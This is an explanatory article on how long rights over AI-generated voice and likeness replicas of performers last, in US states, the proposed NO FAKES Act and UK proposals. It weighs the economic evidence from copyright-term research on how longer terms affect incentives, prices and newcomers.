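# Perpetual rights over AI replicas of people and their effects on new creators

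## What a replica right is and how long it can last

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated voice or image of an identifiable person, in a performance that the person did not give. Film studios produced the first convincing replicas with expensive visual effects. Generative AI has since made them cheap enough for games, advertising and recorded music, and performers who have retired or died can now keep appearing in new work. Control over a person's replicas is valuable, and in the United States it can last for decades after death, or in Tennessee for as long as the owner keeps using it. A company can also obtain control through a contract with no end date. Outside those contracts, the people with the most at stake are newcomers, meaning living performers and creators without an established audience. Economists have long studied how extended copyright terms affect prices and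 the supply of new work. Replicas are too recent for comparable data, so most claims about their effects start from that older research and depend on how far the comparison holds.

In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its online game *Fortnite*, and players could talk with him. A language model wrote his replies, and a speech model delivered them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died the previous September at 93. Jones's family had approved the use. Within days SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes. The union argued that an Epic subsidiary had, without bargaining, replaced the work of members who had earned money for years by imitating Jones in *Star Wars* video games. It did not dispute the family's right to license his voice.

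No actor could have done all of that job, since nobody can improvise with millions of players at once. But a synthetic voice is made from somebody's recordings, and a living impressionist could have licensed theirs. In 2025 only a handful of specialists could have done this, but the number grows with time. If the family, or a company that buys the rights from them, can still license the voice in 2060, actors who are not yet born will be competing with it.

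### Rights, licences and transfers

The most developed American definition of a replica is in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill that would create the first national right over a person's voice and visual likeness. The definition covers a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual", in a recording, image or film where that individual did not perform. It also covers a real performance if someone has altered its fundamental character. It excludes remixing or remastering authorized by the copyright holder. It also excludes human impressions, because they are not computer-generated, but impressions can still lead to lawsuits under other law. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement that used a soundalike.

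The Midler case concerned the right of publicity, which in most of the United States is a matter of state law. This right lets a person control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. A post-mortem right is the part of that control that heirs or buyers hold after the person dies. "Estate" here means whoever holds a dead person's rights, whether a daughter, a former manager or a company with no ties to the family.

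A licence lets somebody else use the right, perhaps exclusively or for one film, while the performer keeps it. An assignment is a sale, after which the seller has no say over the right. Under the Senate bill, a living person could license the right, in most cases for no more than ten years at a time, but could not assign it or lose it in bankruptcy. After the person's death, the heirs could sell the whole right or license it for as long as it lasted. A company could therefore own the right outright only after the performer died. It could sue before then, however, because the bill's term "right holder" includes any entity that has acquired by licence the power to authorise replicas. The Tennessee statute of 2024 that partly inspired the bill protects record labels with artists under contract, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and the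 bill has a similar provision.

The bill would allow some replicas without permission, including those used in news reporting, commentary and parody, as well as documentary or biographical portrayals that are not presented as authentic footage. A newcomer would therefore have some freedom to make a film about a dead singer's life. The bill mainly targets replicas that play new roles or sing new songs, which are also the uses most likely to take work from living people.

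### Why copyright is only a partial guide

Copyright protects a work, such as a film, song or novel, until a date that anyone can calculate. The work then enters the public domain, where anyone may copy, sell or adapt it without asking or paying. The American copyright in the 1930 Marx Brothers film *Animal Crackers* expired at the end of 2025, so a student can now cut it up, restage it or sell copies.

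A replica right attaches to a person. California protects a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years. Groucho Marx died in 1977, so a studio that wanted to use a computer-generated Groucho in a new comedy there would need his heirs' consent until 2047, even where anyone may use his old performances.

A replica right also differs from the copyright in an old film because its owner can keep producing new performances, including in genres that may not exist yet. Each new performance can compete with living performers for the casting, airtime and advertising money they depend on. Evidence about copyright terms therefore applies best to questions about pricing or ownership, which work in much the same way for any exclusive right. It applies less well to hiring, because a reprinted novel does not compete with performers for roles.

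### Three ways for control to last

People use the word "perpetual" loosely about replica rights, and it covers arrangements that behave quite differently.

Tennessee comes closest to a perpetual right. The right lasts for ten years after death, and then for as long as the estate keeps using the person's identity commercially. It ends only if someone proves that the estate went two years without such use. Elvis Presley died 49 years ago and his estate still holds the exclusive right. Under this rule, his heirs or their buyers could keep it for centuries. The ELVIS Act, the state's 2024 amendment, explicitly extended the protection to voice and AI imitation, and left the duration open-ended.

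The NO FAKES Act would create a right that lasts ten years after death and can be renewed five years at a time, on proof of recent public use, until 70 years after death. For a newcomer, the difference from Tennessee's law is smaller than it sounds, because an actor who is 20 when a star dies would be 90 when the last renewal ran out. The renewal rule would help the newcomer more than the 70-year limit, which mostly benefits later generations, because most estates will have no recent use to prove and would lose the right sooner.

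A contract without an end date gives the company permission to use the replica for as long as permission is needed. A performer may sign one at 22, for a day's pay, long before anyone knows what the replica is worth. The contract binds only the parties. If the perpetual licence is not exclusive, the performer can still license the replica to others, while an exclusive one comes close to a sale. The company will usually hold the scans and voice recordings too, which can leave it with the best version of the replica after the legal right has ended.

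### How long the right lasts, place by place

*Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity*, a survey by the legislative tracker MultiState, reports that post-mortem rights last from 10 to 100 years in the American states that recognise them. The table gives the terms that matter most for performers.

| Jurisdiction | Term after death | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | Names voice and AI imitation since 2024 |
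| Indiana | 100 years | Exempts films, television programmes and literary works |
| Oklahoma | 100 years | Mainly advertising and merchandise |
| California | 70 years | Names replicas in films and sound recordings since 2025 |
| New York | 40 years | Names replicas of dead performers since 2021 |
| Wisconsin | None | The statute protects living people only |
| United States (NO FAKES Act, not law) | 10 years, renewable to 70 | Replicas of anyone, famous or not |
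| United Kingdom | None | No personality right for the living either |

A right that lasts longer is not necessarily stronger, because how much work an estate can control also depends on which uses the right covers. Indiana legislators wrote their 100-year term in the 1990s with posters and product endorsements in mind, and they exempted films. The Indiana statute may therefore not cover a replica in a leading role, whereas California's statute clearly does, despite its shorter term.

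Where a person lived at death can determine whether their heirs have any replica right at all. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, and the company that held her rights tried to rely on California's statute. In 2012 a federal appeals court held the company to the position her executors had taken decades earlier, partly for tax reasons, that her home was New York. New York then had no post-mortem right, so the company had no such protection for her likeness. Heirs of lesser-known actors face the same uncertainty, usually without the money to litigate.

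The trend is towards longer terms. *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) found several legislatures considering extending terms of 10 to 20 years to as many as 100. In a 2025 draft, Denmark's government proposed protection against realistic digital imitations for 50 years after death.

### The NO FAKES Act in Congress

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the current bill on 20 May 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, and on 24 June its chairman reported an amended text to the full Senate. According to Roll Call, SAG-AFTRA backed the bill with an open letter of more than 16,000 signatures, and YouTube and TikTok also supported it. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposed it, arguing that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material. A platform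 that made no good-faith effort to take down replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each unauthorised work.

On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's main advocates, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, says Cruz was worried about satire and political images, and quotes an offer to keep working on the text. In the second half of November Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. If it has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

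The reported objections are nearly all about speech. Mike Lee, Alex Padilla and Eric Schmitt raised concerns in committee alongside Cruz, but neither news account mentions any senator questioning the 70-year ceiling. That is a little surprising, because the bill would create property rights in replicas of people who are already dead, and whatever the case for rewarding performers, a new right cannot encourage dead ones to perform more. The U.S. Senate text applies whether a person died before or after enactment, and estates of people who died ten or more years earlier could register a claim if they showed recent use.

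The ceiling might not apply in every state. As introduced in May, the bill preserved claims over digital replicas that state law already recognised on 2 January 2025, the day after California's replica statute took effect. Under that wording, Tennessee's open-ended right would survive alongside a federal right that expires. NetChoice made a related complaint after the committee vote, saying the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised".

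### The United Kingdom

Britain, by contrast, has no right of publicity. A celebrity can sue a shop for implying an endorsement, under the tort of passing off, and can use copyright, privacy or data protection law where the facts fit. *When AI impersonates* (2025), a guide from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the result a "complex patchwork". John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, told reporters that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas. Enser added that a deepfake of an actor's voice probably infringes someone's rights, but those rights may belong to the film studio that owns the recording. The dead have even less protection, because English defamation and data protection law covers only the living. Mishcon de Reya's *Deepfakes of the deceased* found no apparent government plan to extend the criminal law on intimate deepfakes to cover them.

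The performers' union Equity (2026) called for "personality rights" on 30 September, after the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, gave a speech on abusive images. An open letter followed, and on 30 November Bryant (2026) reported in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* that it had more than 6,000 signatories, including Ian McKellen. They ask for rights over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness that anyone could use to stop malicious replicas (full text in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*). Covering mannerisms and movements goes further than the American bill, and a right that broad would need careful limits, since young performers learn largely by borrowing both.

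The letter does not specify how long the rights should last or what happens to them at death. Equity's fuller plan, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), would give professional performers a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods. Agreed periods would at least limit how long contracts last, if performers can hold out for them. The union's recent experience suggests that this is hard, since it won terms on replicas in its new agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body, but failed to secure safeguards on deleting them.

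Other British proposals differ on whether protection should continue after death. Legal scholars have argued for a right that nobody could waive and that would last for 70 years after death. The MP Chi Onwurah proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban "digital twins" of people without their explicit consent, but in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* she lists dead people among the possible exemptions, which would leave anyone free to replicate them. The government has yet to choose. It had planned a consultation on digital replicas for the summer of 2026. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the responsible Commons committee, wrote to ask when it would begin and requested a reply by 30 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The department now promises to start it before the end of the year. Britain has no existing term to defend, so duration is more open there than in any American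 state that already has estates to lobby for a term.

### How duration could affect newcomers

A longer right could help or harm newcomers. The traditional defence of long terms is that a performer or investor who expects more years of income may put more into a career. But the extra income would arrive after the performer's death, so it is unclear how much anyone values it today. An exclusive owner can also charge more than competing suppliers could, or refuse to supply at all, which can keep newcomers from reusing a replica. For example, a young director who wants a dead comedian in a short film needs permission that may cost more than the film.

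Replica rights affect newcomers most directly through hiring, where their effect is also hardest to predict. A producer with a part to fill can license a familiar face or take a chance on an unknown actor, and the estate's fee is one factor in that choice. Here a long right might even protect newcomers. While it lasts, one owner decides how often the dead star works and at what price. When it ends, every producer may cast the star for the cost of the computing. Expiry could therefore give employers a cheap alternative to living actors, whereas the expiry of a copyright gives the public cheap old books. Whether newcomers gain from expiry depends on whether they more often want to use replicas or lose work to them.

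Listeners and viewers have limited time, and established performers whose replicas never retire may take up more of it, even when no replica is cast in a newcomer's place. The longer a right lasts, the more chances heirs have to sell it, and companies that buy many estates could negotiate terms with studios and platforms that no individual can match. A beginner with no bargaining power may also permanently sign away the rights to their own replica and later have to compete with it for parts. Where a right lasts only if it is used, an estate has a reason to use a replica it would otherwise have left idle.

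## How much a longer right adds to the reward for creating

The case for long rights starts with the low cost of copying. A novelist or singer may work for years before earning any money, and a rival could then copy the result for almost nothing. An exclusive right lets creators recover what they spent, and a longer right gives them more years of income. Supporters of long replica rights can similarly argue that an actor has one more reason to spend a decade in small parts if replicas of their voice will earn money for their grandchildren.

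The argument that a longer right encourages new work assumes that stronger protection raises creators' income and that the extra income leads them to create more. Hui and Png separate these two effects in *On the Supply of Creative Work*. The effect on income can mostly be worked out by arithmetic. The effect on how much people create is harder to determine, and the best evidence on it comes from Italian opera, the film industry and the ledgers of nineteenth-century publishers.

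### The value of a replica right at death

Suppose a dead performer's replica brings in A dollars a year, after costs and inflation. A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. The discount rate, r, measures how fast value shrinks with delay. A dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, which at 7% comes to 50 cents for a ten-year wait and less than one cent for a 70-year wait. Adding up all the payments from death until the right ends T years later gives its value at death:

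V = (A/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

As T grows, e^(−rT) approaches zero, so a perpetual right is worth A/r. Income after year T makes up a share e^(−rT) of that value. At a 7% discount rate, about half the value comes from income after year 10 and less than 1% from income after year 70.

The table gives V, in millions of dollars, for a replica that earns $1 million a year at the time of death. In the last two columns, that income grows by 3% a year or falls by 4%.

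| Length of right after death | Steady income, 7% rate | Steady income, 3% rate | Growing income, 7% rate | Fading income, 7% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| 70 years | 14.2 | 29.3 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| No end | 14.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 9.1 |

With steady income and a 7% discount rate, making a 70-year right perpetual adds about $106,000 to a value of $14.2 million. At 3%, it adds $4.1 million to $29.3 million, a gain of 14%. The financial case for a perpetual right therefore depends heavily on how much its owner values distant income. An investor might well ask for 7% because a dead star's popularity is uncertain. A 3% rate would suit a much safer income, or a family planning for later generations.

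### What a young performer would count

Those are values on the day of death, but a longer right would have to influence choices the performer makes decades earlier. For a performer with 40 years left to live, which is on the short side for a beginner, each dollar of value at death is worth about 6 cents now at 7%. The perpetual right is therefore worth $0.87 million today, the 70-year right $0.86 million and the ten-year right $0.44 million. The perpetual right is worth only about $6,500 more than the 70-year one.

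Even that small gap assumes a performer who is certain to become famous enough for a replica to earn $1 million a year, and almost nobody becomes that famous. If the chance is one in a thousand, which is generous, the perpetual, 70-year and ten-year rights are worth about $869, $862 and $437. Extending the right from ten years to 70 adds about $425 to the expected reward for a whole career, and extending it from 70 years to forever adds about $6. At a 3% rate, the perpetual right is worth about $1,200 more than the 70-year one, which is still very little compared with the pay from a few weeks of steady work each year.

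People who go into acting may overrate their odds, and a beginner who believed in a one-in-twenty chance of success would arrive at about $320 instead of $6. Some performers also care about their families, or about how the public will remember them, in ways that a discount rate captures badly. But the wish to prevent degrading uses is a reason for a veto, which need not come with a right that heirs can sell.

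### Income that grows or fades

The assumption of steady income is probably wrong. If income grows by g a year, r − g replaces r in the formula, and if it fades by d a year, r + d does. With 3% growth and a 7% discount rate, the effective rate is 4%, and the perpetual right is worth $1.5 million more at death than the 70-year right. For the performer with 40 years to live and a one-in-a-thousand chance, that difference is worth about $92 today. If g matched r forever, the perpetual right would have no finite value, because later payments would be worth as much today as earlier ones. No estate's income can outgrow the return on other investments indefinitely, but a buyer may believe for a while that one will.

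Most creative work earns less as it ages. Rappaport (1998), in *Copyright Term Extension*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, sampled books whose owners had renewed their copyrights between 1951 and 1970 and found 11.9% still in print. Rappaport put the annual loss at about 3.8% of surviving titles, though 11.9% survival over an average of 37 years implies a loss closer to 6%. At either rate, the decline makes the length of a right matter less. If earnings fall 4% a year, the first ten years after death account for two thirds of the present value of a perpetual right, and the years after the seventieth account for about $4,000 of the $9.1 million total.

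Replicas may lose commercial value more slowly than books, since an estate can keep putting a dead actor into new work, and each appearance introduces the actor to people who never saw the original work. Songs offer a rough comparison, because they can also return in new performances. Rappaport found that popular songs of the 1920s and 1930s earned their money mainly through newer recordings, but they were still dropping out of the record catalogues at 3.6% a year, almost the same rate as books. A replica can do more than a song, but it will also face more competitors every year as more famous people die and leave usable recordings. Until there are data, a rate of decline close to that of songs seems a reasonable starting guess.

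### The economists' brief and the reply to it

In 2002 seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, made a similar calculation for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. The case was a challenge to a 1998 law that added 20 years to copyright terms for both new and existing works, extending an individual author's copyright from 50 years after death to 70. The law kept Eric Eldred, who published old books online, from using titles he had expected to be free of copyright.

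Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002), in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, considered an author who lives 30 years after writing a book that earns the same royalty every year. The old law gave the book 80 years of income and the new law 100. At a 7% discount rate, which they thought realistic and perhaps low for such uncertain income, the extra 20 years added 0.33% to the book's value on the day the author finished it. The gain was 1.28% with a 5% rate and 0.04% with a 10% rate. At 7%, moving from 100 years to a perpetual copyright would add at most another 0.12%. They noted that assuming constant royalties overstates the gain from the extension, since most works lose value as they age. Rappaport had estimated a gain of about 3%, using a 4% rate and the 75-year term that then applied to works owned by companies.

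The Court still upheld the law, and Liebowitz and Margolis (2005) sharply criticized the brief's reasoning in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh In on Copyright*. They accepted that the extra payments were small but argued that the effect on output need not be. If many would-be authors sit just below the income at which writing becomes worthwhile, a slight increase could bring in a lot of them, such as someone who could at last give up a day job and write full time. They also argued that the brief had blurred the timing of the effects. Any additional books would benefit readers straight away, whereas the harm from keeping other books under copyright for longer begins only after the old term would have run out.

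Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to how the lifespan of works was estimated. Most books never sell much, so averages over all books are a poor guide to the titles that earn most of the money. In their sample of 236 titles from the 1920s, mostly ones that reviewers had noticed, 41% were still in print after 58 years, including 54% of the best-sellers. This objection applies well to replicas, since only the most famous estates will have much to license. It weakens the argument that income fades over time, but it doesn't affect discounting. Even if income stays steady, discounting at 7% reduces the present value of the years beyond the seventieth to almost nothing.

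The point about authors on the brink depends on how strongly creators respond to income, and neither side of the dispute had figures for that. Telang and Waldfogel later produced some for Indian cinema, where video recorders and cable television spread unpaid viewing between 1985 and 2000. Film revenues fell by a third to a half, and the number of new films, which had been growing for 25 years, dropped markedly. They estimated a supply elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7, meaning that a 1% change in revenue changes the number of new films by 0.2% to 0.7%.

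Those figures allow a rough test using a hypothetical star who earns $1 million a year for 40 years until death, and whose replica then earns just as much each year. At a 7% discount rate, lengthening the post-mortem right from 70 years to forever raises the present value of the star's total income, including the replica's, by about 0.05%. Even at the higher elasticity, that would mean roughly one extra performance in 3,000. Lengthening the right from ten years to 70 adds about 3%, which would mean between 0.6% and 2% more work. That effect is small but plausible. However, the estimate applies only to people with a star's prospects, and it uses an elasticity taken from producers who lost revenue within months of a film's release. Income that arrives after death is unlikely to have as strong an effect.

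Liebowitz and Margolis themselves doubted that revenue in 2110 was much of an incentive for the rapper Eminem. They suggested that there might be many authors for whom a small extra reward would decide whether they create a work, but they had no evidence of this.

### What happened when terms changed

Before 1801, a theatre manager paid an Italian composer once for an opera's score, and after the premiere other theatres could stage the work without paying the composer. Napoleon's victories then brought French law to Lombardy and Venetia, including an exclusive right for the composer's life plus ten years for the heirs. Most of the other Italian states came under French influence after 1804, when France was exporting a civil code that contained no copyright, and they had no copyright until 1826 or later. Because the dates depended on battles, thriving opera scenes are unlikely to have caused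 the law.

Giorcelli and Moser's *Copyright and Creativity* (2020) covers 2,598 operas by 705 composers in eight states from 1770 to 1900. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places affected by a law with the change in similar places that were not. After 1801, Lombardy and Venetia each produced about 2.2 more new operas a year than the trend in the other states would predict, compared with an average of 1.4 before. The increase was still 66% without Milan and Venice, the cultural capitals. The new operas were also more successful. The number listed in a standard record of notable performances rose from 0.1 to 0.6 a year in each of the two states, and from 0.1 to 0.2 elsewhere.

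This is strong evidence that a basic right encourages creative work, and surviving contracts help explain why. In 1802 the manager of La Scala in Milan agreed to pay the composer Giuseppe Mosca 3,500 francs for a score and another 250 for each repeat performance that season, so the extra money arrived within months.

Longer terms had no comparable effect. Lombardy and Venetia extended their terms from ten years after death to 30 in 1840, and to 40 in the 1860s as they joined the new Kingdom of Italy. Each state produced 5.59 new operas a year under the original term, 5.60 after the first extension and 5.1 after the second. When Giorcelli and Moser widened the comparison to all of Italy, the extension to 30 years was associated with a fall of about two operas a year. A longer right alone is unlikely to have caused that fall, so other changes were probably involved, and Giorcelli and Moser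 describe these estimates as less secure than the ones for 1801. The figures make a large gain from longer terms unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

Very few operas stayed on stage long enough for the extensions to matter. Of the operas written between 1781 and 1820, only about 4% were still performed 39 years after the premiere, when an average composer's right would have expired under the original term. Operas that lasted that long then disappeared slowly. Of 173 notable operas, theatres still performed 27 after 39 years and 20 after 69, a loss of only about 1% a year. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view that hits tend to last. It also means that a longer term benefits the heirs of a few very successful people, who would probably have had the same careers without it.

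More income can even reduce output. Giuseppe Verdi wrote 14 operas in the 1840s, and in an 1858 letter he wrote of his "galley years". He slowed down as performance fees made him rich, writing seven operas in the 1850s and one in each of the last three decades of the century. He may have slowed down because he was getting older, and several of the late works are among his best.

For performers, the equivalent of the 1801 law is control over their replicas while they are alive, which most American states already provide in some form. A post-mortem right resembles the later Italian extensions, but is even less connected to the performer's own work. Those extensions covered works that composers had already been paid to write, whereas a replica's licence fees come from performances that the dead person never gave.

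Png and Wang (2016), in *Copyright law and the supply of creative work*, tracked film production in 23 mostly rich countries, 19 of which lengthened copyright between 1991 and 2005. They found no statistically robust evidence that longer terms were associated with more films. An effect should be easier to find in film than in most creative work, because films stay valuable longer and their producers are companies used to calculating future revenue. The study cannot exclude a very small effect. An increase of a third of one per cent, or one film in 300, would be far smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year. But if many producers had needed only a slightly longer term to make a film worthwhile, the increase should have been visible.

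The best evidence that a longer right can raise a creator's income comes from payments to British novelists. In 1814 Parliament extended copyright from 28 years to 28 years or the author's lifetime, whichever was longer. The Act also raised the price of books. In *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, MacGarvie and Moser (2015) used publishers' ledgers and letters to record what 105 authors received for 207 works of fiction between 1800 and 1829. The median payment roughly doubled after the Act, from £83.81 to £166.48 in 1800 pounds.

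Some of that increase came from Sir Walter Scott, whose first novel came out the year of the Act. Scott averaged £2,571 for each of 15 later novels, about ten times what other authors received. Without Scott, the median still rose by 59%. The increase came almost entirely from lump sums, which publishers paid for the copyright. The median did not rise for authors who shared profits instead. Writers under 30, who stood to gain the most extra years, received about five times as much in lump sums as before, but this is based on five books before the Act and five after.

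MacGarvie and Moser do not claim that the Act caused the increase, because there was no unaffected group to compare these authors with and the market for novels was changing in other ways. They expect little gain from extending terms that already run for decades after death. Under the Act, however, a publisher who expected to sell a book for longer could pay more for it at once, while the author was still able to write.

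The NO FAKES Act's limits on sales and licences by living people would make it hard for a performer to do the same. Nearly all the value of a long post-mortem right would go to heirs and whoever buys from them, so the longer term could influence a performer's choices only if the performer cares about what happens after death.

### Performers who are already dead

A longer right gives no incentive to people who have died, whatever the discount rate. Akerlof and colleagues called the extra payments to owners of existing copyrights a windfall, and Liebowitz and Margolis agreed that a longer term could not lead to the creation of works that already existed.

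One reply is that living performers will expect Congress to be as generous to their own estates. The brief used the 0.12% figure to argue that terms are already so long that even a promise of perpetual protection adds almost nothing to the reward for creating. Another reply is that the windfall gives owners more money for new projects. A record company that earned more from a dead singer might sign more unknown ones. Akerlof and colleagues objected that a company should already be funding every project that covers its cost of capital, borrowing if it must, and has no reason to fund worse ones just because it has more money. They allowed an exception for artists who cannot borrow, but few struggling artists own a right that is about to expire.

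The estates have a great deal at stake. Suppose the replica that earns a steady $1 million a year has ten years left on its 70-year right. At the 7% rate, those ten years are worth $7.2 million and a perpetual right would be worth $14.3 million, so the owner should be willing to spend up to $7.1 million to have the limit removed. The beginner with a one-in-a-thousand chance gains $6 from the same change. Liebowitz and Margolis noted that the dispute over the 1998 law was mainly about old works for this reason. The owners of Dr. Seuss, *Stuart Little* and the Madeline books filed briefs supporting the law.

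### Investment by estates

The serious argument for extending the right to dead people is that someone has to invest in them. Film decays without care, archives need cataloguing, and publishers take a risk on every new edition. Rappaport thought people would put less effort into this for works that nobody owned. A good replica similarly requires spending on restoring old recordings, building the voice and face, hiring a living performer to supply the movement, and promoting the result.

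Liebowitz and Margolis argued that a studio would hesitate to spend more than $125 million on a film, as one did on *The Grinch* (2000), if anyone could put the character in pornography or cigarette advertisements just before the release. They also worried about overuse, and compared producers who can all use a character for free to fishermen on a lake that nobody owns. If six studios cast the same dead comedian in one summer, each keeps its own profit and ignores the harm to the others when audiences get bored of the comedian.

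According to the brief, owners who invest in a brand already have trademarks and rights of publicity to protect them. That answer was about copyright, and it does not carry over to replicas, because the length of the right of publicity is itself in dispute. The brief's other point, that an improvement such as a translation has its own copyright, does carry over. A new film also has its own copyright, whatever happens to the right over the face in it. Once the replica right ended, rivals could make other films with the dead comedian but could not copy that one.

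Investment does not need perpetual protection either. At a 7% discount rate, 20 years of steady income are worth about three quarters as much as the same income forever. A fixed term may discourage investment near its end, since a studio planning a film with two years left on the right would have little time before rivals could use the same replica. Renewal could reduce this problem for estates that keep investing. But Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that studios make plenty of expensive films from public-domain stories and characters without exclusive rights to them. They asked whether having an owner would lead to more or better films of this kind, and said that economists did not yet know. No one has yet been able to study the question for replicas.

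## Price and availability when exclusive rights end

The traditional case for long rights rests partly on rewarding new work and partly on looking after works that already exist. The second argument would apply as much to a comedian who died in 1977 as to one starting out today. Before Congress lengthened American copyright in 1998, supporters of the extension argued that publishers would neglect old works without owners, and that anyone who did reproduce them might do so badly. If they were right, audiences would lose something whenever a replica right ended. Opponents expected expiry to bring in competitors, who would make old material cheaper and easier to find. Researchers have since tested both views on novels, audiobooks and pop records. Most of the results favour expiry, though the most detailed study of book sales does not.

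### The case for having an owner

Jack Valenti, who ran the American film studios' trade association, gave the best-known version of the claim that works are neglected once their copyright ends. "A public domain work is an orphan," he told a Senate committee in 1995, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's research. The economic argument behind the remark is that rivals can free ride. If a publisher restores and advertises an old novel in the public domain, rivals who spent nothing will also sell more copies, so the publisher may not bother.

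Flynn, Giblin and Petitjean (2019), in *What Happens When Books Enter the Public Domain?*, traced this argument through the congressional record. The federal commissioner of patents testified to "ample evidence" that copyright expiry made works neither cheaper nor more widely available, but cited none. When the Supreme Court upheld the copyright extension in 2003, it accepted that Congress could rationally have believed such predictions. The legal scholar Mark Lemley replied that nobody thinks a company needs a perpetual monopoly to keep making paper clips, and that such a monopoly would probably make them more expensive and harder to get.

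The claim about bad copies is simpler: careless editions may put people off the original.

### How a longer term raised book prices

Modern copyright lasts so long that its effect on price is hard to measure. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner found that only 174 of 10,027 books from 1930 were still in print in 2001, so the survivors are a very unusual group to study. Copyright terms were much shorter in early nineteenth-century Britain, and an accident of drafting lengthened some of them far more than others.

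The change came in the 1814 Act that preceded the jump in novelists' pay. Under the old rules, a book got a second 14 years of protection only if the author was still alive when the first 14 ended. The Act gave every book at least 28 years, which doubled the protection for books whose authors died before the first 14 ended. Living authors gained almost nothing on average, because the typical author was 42 when a book first came out and could expect to live another 28 years.

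*Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) used that gap in a difference-in-differences study. It compared how prices changed after 1814 for books by dead authors and books by living authors, so that anything affecting both, such as steam printing or rising literacy, would cancel out. Doubling the term was associated with prices about 50% higher.

An earlier draft, *Dead Poet's Property* (2015), covers 1,072 editions from 1790 to 1840, including 902 of titles no more than 14 years old. Among those 902, the average price of a dead author's book rose from 17.7 shillings before the Act to 37.6 after it, when a working man earned about nine shillings a week. The average for living authors fell from 17.6 to 16.9. The draft put the effect at 147%, far above the published figure. A more cautious estimate seems right, because only 45 of the 902 editions were by dead authors, and a few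 lavish ones could pull up the average. Still, the increase remained large when the economists left out Sir Walter Scott and Lord Byron, whose posthumous volumes were among the most expensive.

Li and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether readers had developed a taste for dead authors after 1814. They repeated the comparison on books that the law should not have affected, those whose authors died 20 years after the first edition. These books already had their full 28 years of copyright under the old rules. Their prices rose by only 3.3 shillings relative to those of books by living authors, a difference well within chance. With 68 editions, the test could have missed a moderate change in taste.

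The Act is a better natural experiment than most because of the politics behind it. Parliament added the clause on dead authors three days before the bill passed, with hardly any discussion. Publishers cared more about a duty to give free copies to 11 libraries. In 1818 Owen Rees of the publisher Longman told a committee that the firm would give up the additional 14 years to end that duty.

Publishers with more years of copyright left could sell to the richest readers first and cut the price later. Thomas Moore's poem *Lalla Rookh* cost 42 shillings in 1817, then 14 shillings for some years, and 2.5 shillings by 1855. When the copyright ended in 1859, two rival publishers published editions at 1.5 shillings. Some readers knew to wait for the price to fall. In 1813 the writer Hannah More told her bookseller to send Scott's *Rokeby* as soon as it cost 12 shillings.

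A simple model illustrates the reasoning. Copies cost nothing to make, and the most each buyer would pay is spread evenly between zero and £1. A publisher with one year of protection earns most by charging 50p, and half the buyers pay. With two years, it earns most by charging about 67p in the first year and 33p in the second. The opening price is a third higher because the publisher can wait until the second year to sell to buyers who would pay only a middling price. The model assumes that buyers do not wait for the cut, and the increase in the opening price is smaller if they do.

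### The premium on popular titles

Modern price gaps are smaller on average and concentrated in the titles people still want. Most of the research relies on a cutoff date in American copyright law. Until 2019, books published before 1923 were in the public domain, while later ones could remain under copyright if their owners had renewed it. Flynn and colleagues summarise a 2008 study in which the law professor Paul Heald compared 334 novels, mostly bestsellers, from the ten years on either side of that cutoff. The average lowest price was the same for both groups, but among the 20 most popular titles from each, the copyrighted ones cost 81% more.

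Liebowitz, one of the two critics of the economists' brief in *Eldred*, nevertheless reached a similar conclusion in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* (2023). Liebowitz found that the average premium on copyrighted novels was close to the royalty a publisher would normally pay an author, but considerably larger for the better-selling editions. An obscure novel competes with thousands of others, so its owner cannot charge much extra, but a reader who wants *Of Mice and Men* is less likely to accept a substitute.

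### The missing decades on Amazon

In *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, Heald (2014) tested whether copyrighted books are easier to find than public-domain ones, as they should be if owners keep old works available. Heald drew book identification numbers at random, looked them up on Amazon and sorted the 2,266 fiction titles available as new copies by decade of first publication. The sample had 38 books from the 1880s and 25 from the 1980s, although publishers had issued about seven times as many books in the 1980s. Titles were plentiful up to the 1920s, scarce from the 1930s to the 1980s and common again after that.

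The Illusion of More's *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright* points out a flaw in the method. Public-domain books come in many editions, each with its own number, so a random draw is more likely to find them. Heald adjusted for this. In *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, a press article reposted on downes.ca, Heald gives the example of *Paradise Lost*, which has 401 numbers, while a forgotten novel has one.

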